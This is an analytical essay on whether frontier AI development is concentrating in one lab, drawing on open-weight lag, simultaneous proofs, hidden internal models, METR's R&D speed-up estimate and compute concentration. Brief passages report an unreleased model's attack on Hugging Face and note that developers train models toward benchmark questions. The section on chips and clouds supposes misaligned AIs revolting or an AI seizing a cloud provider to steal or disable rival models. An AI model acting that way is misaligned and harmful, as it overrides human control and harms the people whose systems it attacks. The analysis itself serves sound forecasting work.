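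Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags are not unusual. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

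Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Open-weight models have therefore stayed a few months behind the frontier as it advanced. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that on September 1, 2026, the four best models on another index were closed and the next four were open.

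Public tests probably make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models' lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can, deliberately or by accident, train a model towards published questions and raise its score more than its ability.

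The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI has found that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer four months behind is about 4.7 points behind. If progress doubles in speed, the same four-month lag is a gap of about 9.3 points.

### One model for eleven kinds of work

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. The same few models compete in all eleven, whereas such a test would make little sense in Drexler's world of services.

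They do have different strengths. Kan and colleagues placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. Lee found the same pattern in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software. Five months earlier, Anthropic had led in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest questions and GPT-5.5 about 75%, although the two were fairly close on Epoch AI's overall index. These advantages move from one general model to another within months, so they look like temporary results of how each company trained its latest model.

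Even models that developers sell for one job turn out to be general. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.1 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 151.4 of its general-purpose counterpart, Kimi K2.6. A specialized coding model of the kind Drexler described in 2019 would do well on code and fail at nearly everything else. The index includes coding tests, which help such a model, but those tests alone couldn't produce a score that high.

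Drexler's picture is more accurate about how people use AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A manager who can't hand over a whole job to a model will still hand over parts of it, so the model provides services. Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, points out that a task becomes far cheaper once an open-weight model can do it. Customers therefore have a reason to use a smaller model wherever it is good enough, as Drexler expected, though the smaller model is usually general-purpose too.

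### The same discoveries twice

Developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so it also helps to look at hard open problems, which nobody designed as a test. If one company were far ahead, it should solve these problems well before its rivals.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models had found the core of the method on October 16. On November 23 both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since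 the late 1970s.

If one company had been six months behind and both had worked on these problems as soon as their models were good enough, their results should have come about six months apart. Two pairs of results within five weeks are hard to explain with a lag that long.

However, the companies may have been able to solve the problem before they published. Two proofs of a problem open for more than forty years are unlikely to come out on the same day by chance. One company may have held its proof back until the other published. In that case, both had a proof by November 23, but one could have had it for weeks.

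Timing can also depend on what the companies chose to work on. Perhaps both had models in August that could have refuted the hypothesis, but neither tried until October. The coincidence would then reflect the companies' interests and be weak evidence of whose model was stronger. A company can also get a result first by spending more on it, as OpenAI may have done when it ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

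We should also count the discoveries that only one company made. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs. Since both companies have results that the other hasn't matched, these discoveries are also consistent with a close race. They would suggest a real lead if they had all come from one company.

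### Models that outsiders can't test

Public indexes rank only the models that companies release. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came mostly from a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Two companies' public models can therefore tie even when their internal models differ greatly. Suppose both companies' best public models score 174, but one company has nothing better, while the other has an unreleased model that would score 190 but failed its safety tests. The index would show a tie, making the more careful company look weaker than it is.

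Raschka warns that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so open-weight models may be further behind than it shows. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Fable 5.1 internally for four months before it released Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about seven months behind on December 3 instead of three.

The hidden part of the frontier may grow. People at both companies are discussing whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Customers would get access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, which would look to them much like Drexler's services. But each company would run its products on one general model, and only the company could use that model's full abilities.

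Withholding models could also slow the followers down, because rivals need to query a model to distil it. The top two companies might then pull away from everyone else quickly, while a chart of public models would still show the usual gap of three or four months.

### Whether one company is pulling away

One company could gain a lead if AI speeds up its AI research more than its competitors'. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for such a speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

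The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests this figure may be lower because the scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

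We can work out what such speeds would do to a tie. Suppose one company keeps improving by 14 points a year while the other multiplies that rate by one of METR's figures:

| Speed-up at one company only | Gap after one year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4 points |
| 1.4 times | 5.6 points |
| 2 times | 14 points |
| 2.9 times | 26.6 points |

A gap of 1.4 points would be within the margin of error, while a gap of 26.6 points would be larger than the one between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which were released fifteen months apart. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a gap like this would open only if its rivals didn't speed up as well.

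In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one jump in their rate of progress. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic may have gained the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, a year later than OpenAI did. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had likewise suggested that Anthropic might just have caught up after lagging on Epoch AI's index.

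This explanation fits the scores in the table well, since Anthropic went from more than five points behind OpenAI to level with it. The explanation also leaves METR's judgement about AI assistance with little public support. The public can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the information could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks its research would help rivals, but most companies think that about their own research.

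Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it to follow instructions, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

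This too may be a delayed gain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If two years of progress arrive within a few months, the trend line will be steep even if the company's researchers work no faster than before. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

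The loss data are also hard to use for comparing companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and he notes that labs rarely share such data. Loss falls over time at both companies, but it depends on the text a model has to predict, so we can't use it to rank two companies' models unless both predict the same text. Loss also doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code, so two companies with equal losses could have very different agents.

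If AI is speeding up AI research, a small lead could matter more even if it stays the same number of months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings make it moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. If progress rose tenfold, from 14 points a year to 140, a follower two months behind would be 23 points behind.

We don't know whether a lead of 23 points would be a decisive strategic advantage. The index measures performance on tests, but a company's AI would also need access to computers, money and machines before it could overpower anyone. Two months may not be long enough to get them, though the leader may already have them.

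### Chips, clouds and independent powers

Epoch AI's table lists recent models from at least nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models. Neither count measures how many independent powers there are.

Most of these developers rely on the same few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the three largest cloud businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent at least some of their computing power from cloud companies. Google is Anthropic's competitor, its supplier and one of its investors. Chinese developers have some chips of their own but have also depended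 on foreign designs and equipment.

Economists have a simple way to estimate how many equal-sized firms a market effectively has, which is to square each firm's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Suppose two developers each control 30% of the computing power for AI, a third controls 20%, and six others divide the remaining 20% equally. There are nine developers, but effectively about 4.4:

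1 / (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 6 × 0.033²) ≈ 4.4

Suppose the two largest rent all their computing power from one cloud company, which could switch both off. If we count them as one, the number falls to about 2.5.

The right calculation depends on the danger. For a war or a race between owners, the people who can cut off a developer's chips are part of the balance of power, and a government may control several developers at once. For a revolt by misaligned AIs, the number of model families and whether their flaws are related matter more. Thousands of companies might run Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own machines without adding a new model family.

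Concentration in hardware might make it easier to cut off a rogue AI's chip supply, as Aschenbrenner suggested, but it also gives attackers a shared target. An AI that took over a large cloud company's systems might be able to steal or shut down several rivals' models, and so gain an advantage it never had in research.

### Which picture fits

| Feature | Best fit at the end of 2026 | What would change the verdict |
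|---|---|---|
| Lead among released models | A few rival families | One company stays ahead and its margin keeps growing |
| Range of abilities | A few rival families | Systems built for one field beat general models in most fields |
| How customers use AI | Separate services, mostly provided by general models | Customers routinely give one agent a whole job |
| Major discoveries | A few rival families | Rivals try for months to match one company's results and fail |
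| Progress inside companies | Unclear | Outsiders compare internal models directly |
| Chips and cloud computing | One or a few dominant powers, all run by people | Developers get independent supplies |

The entry on progress inside companies is most likely to overturn the others, because a company with a much better internal model could already be far ahead without any sign of it in the public scores. Outside evaluators could check by testing every company's strongest internal model on the same day, with questions no company had seen. They could also measure each model's pretraining loss on the same text. If these tests found a gap of 5 points in one quarter and 15 in the next, it would be wrong to describe the companies as a few matched rivals, even if their public models were still tied.
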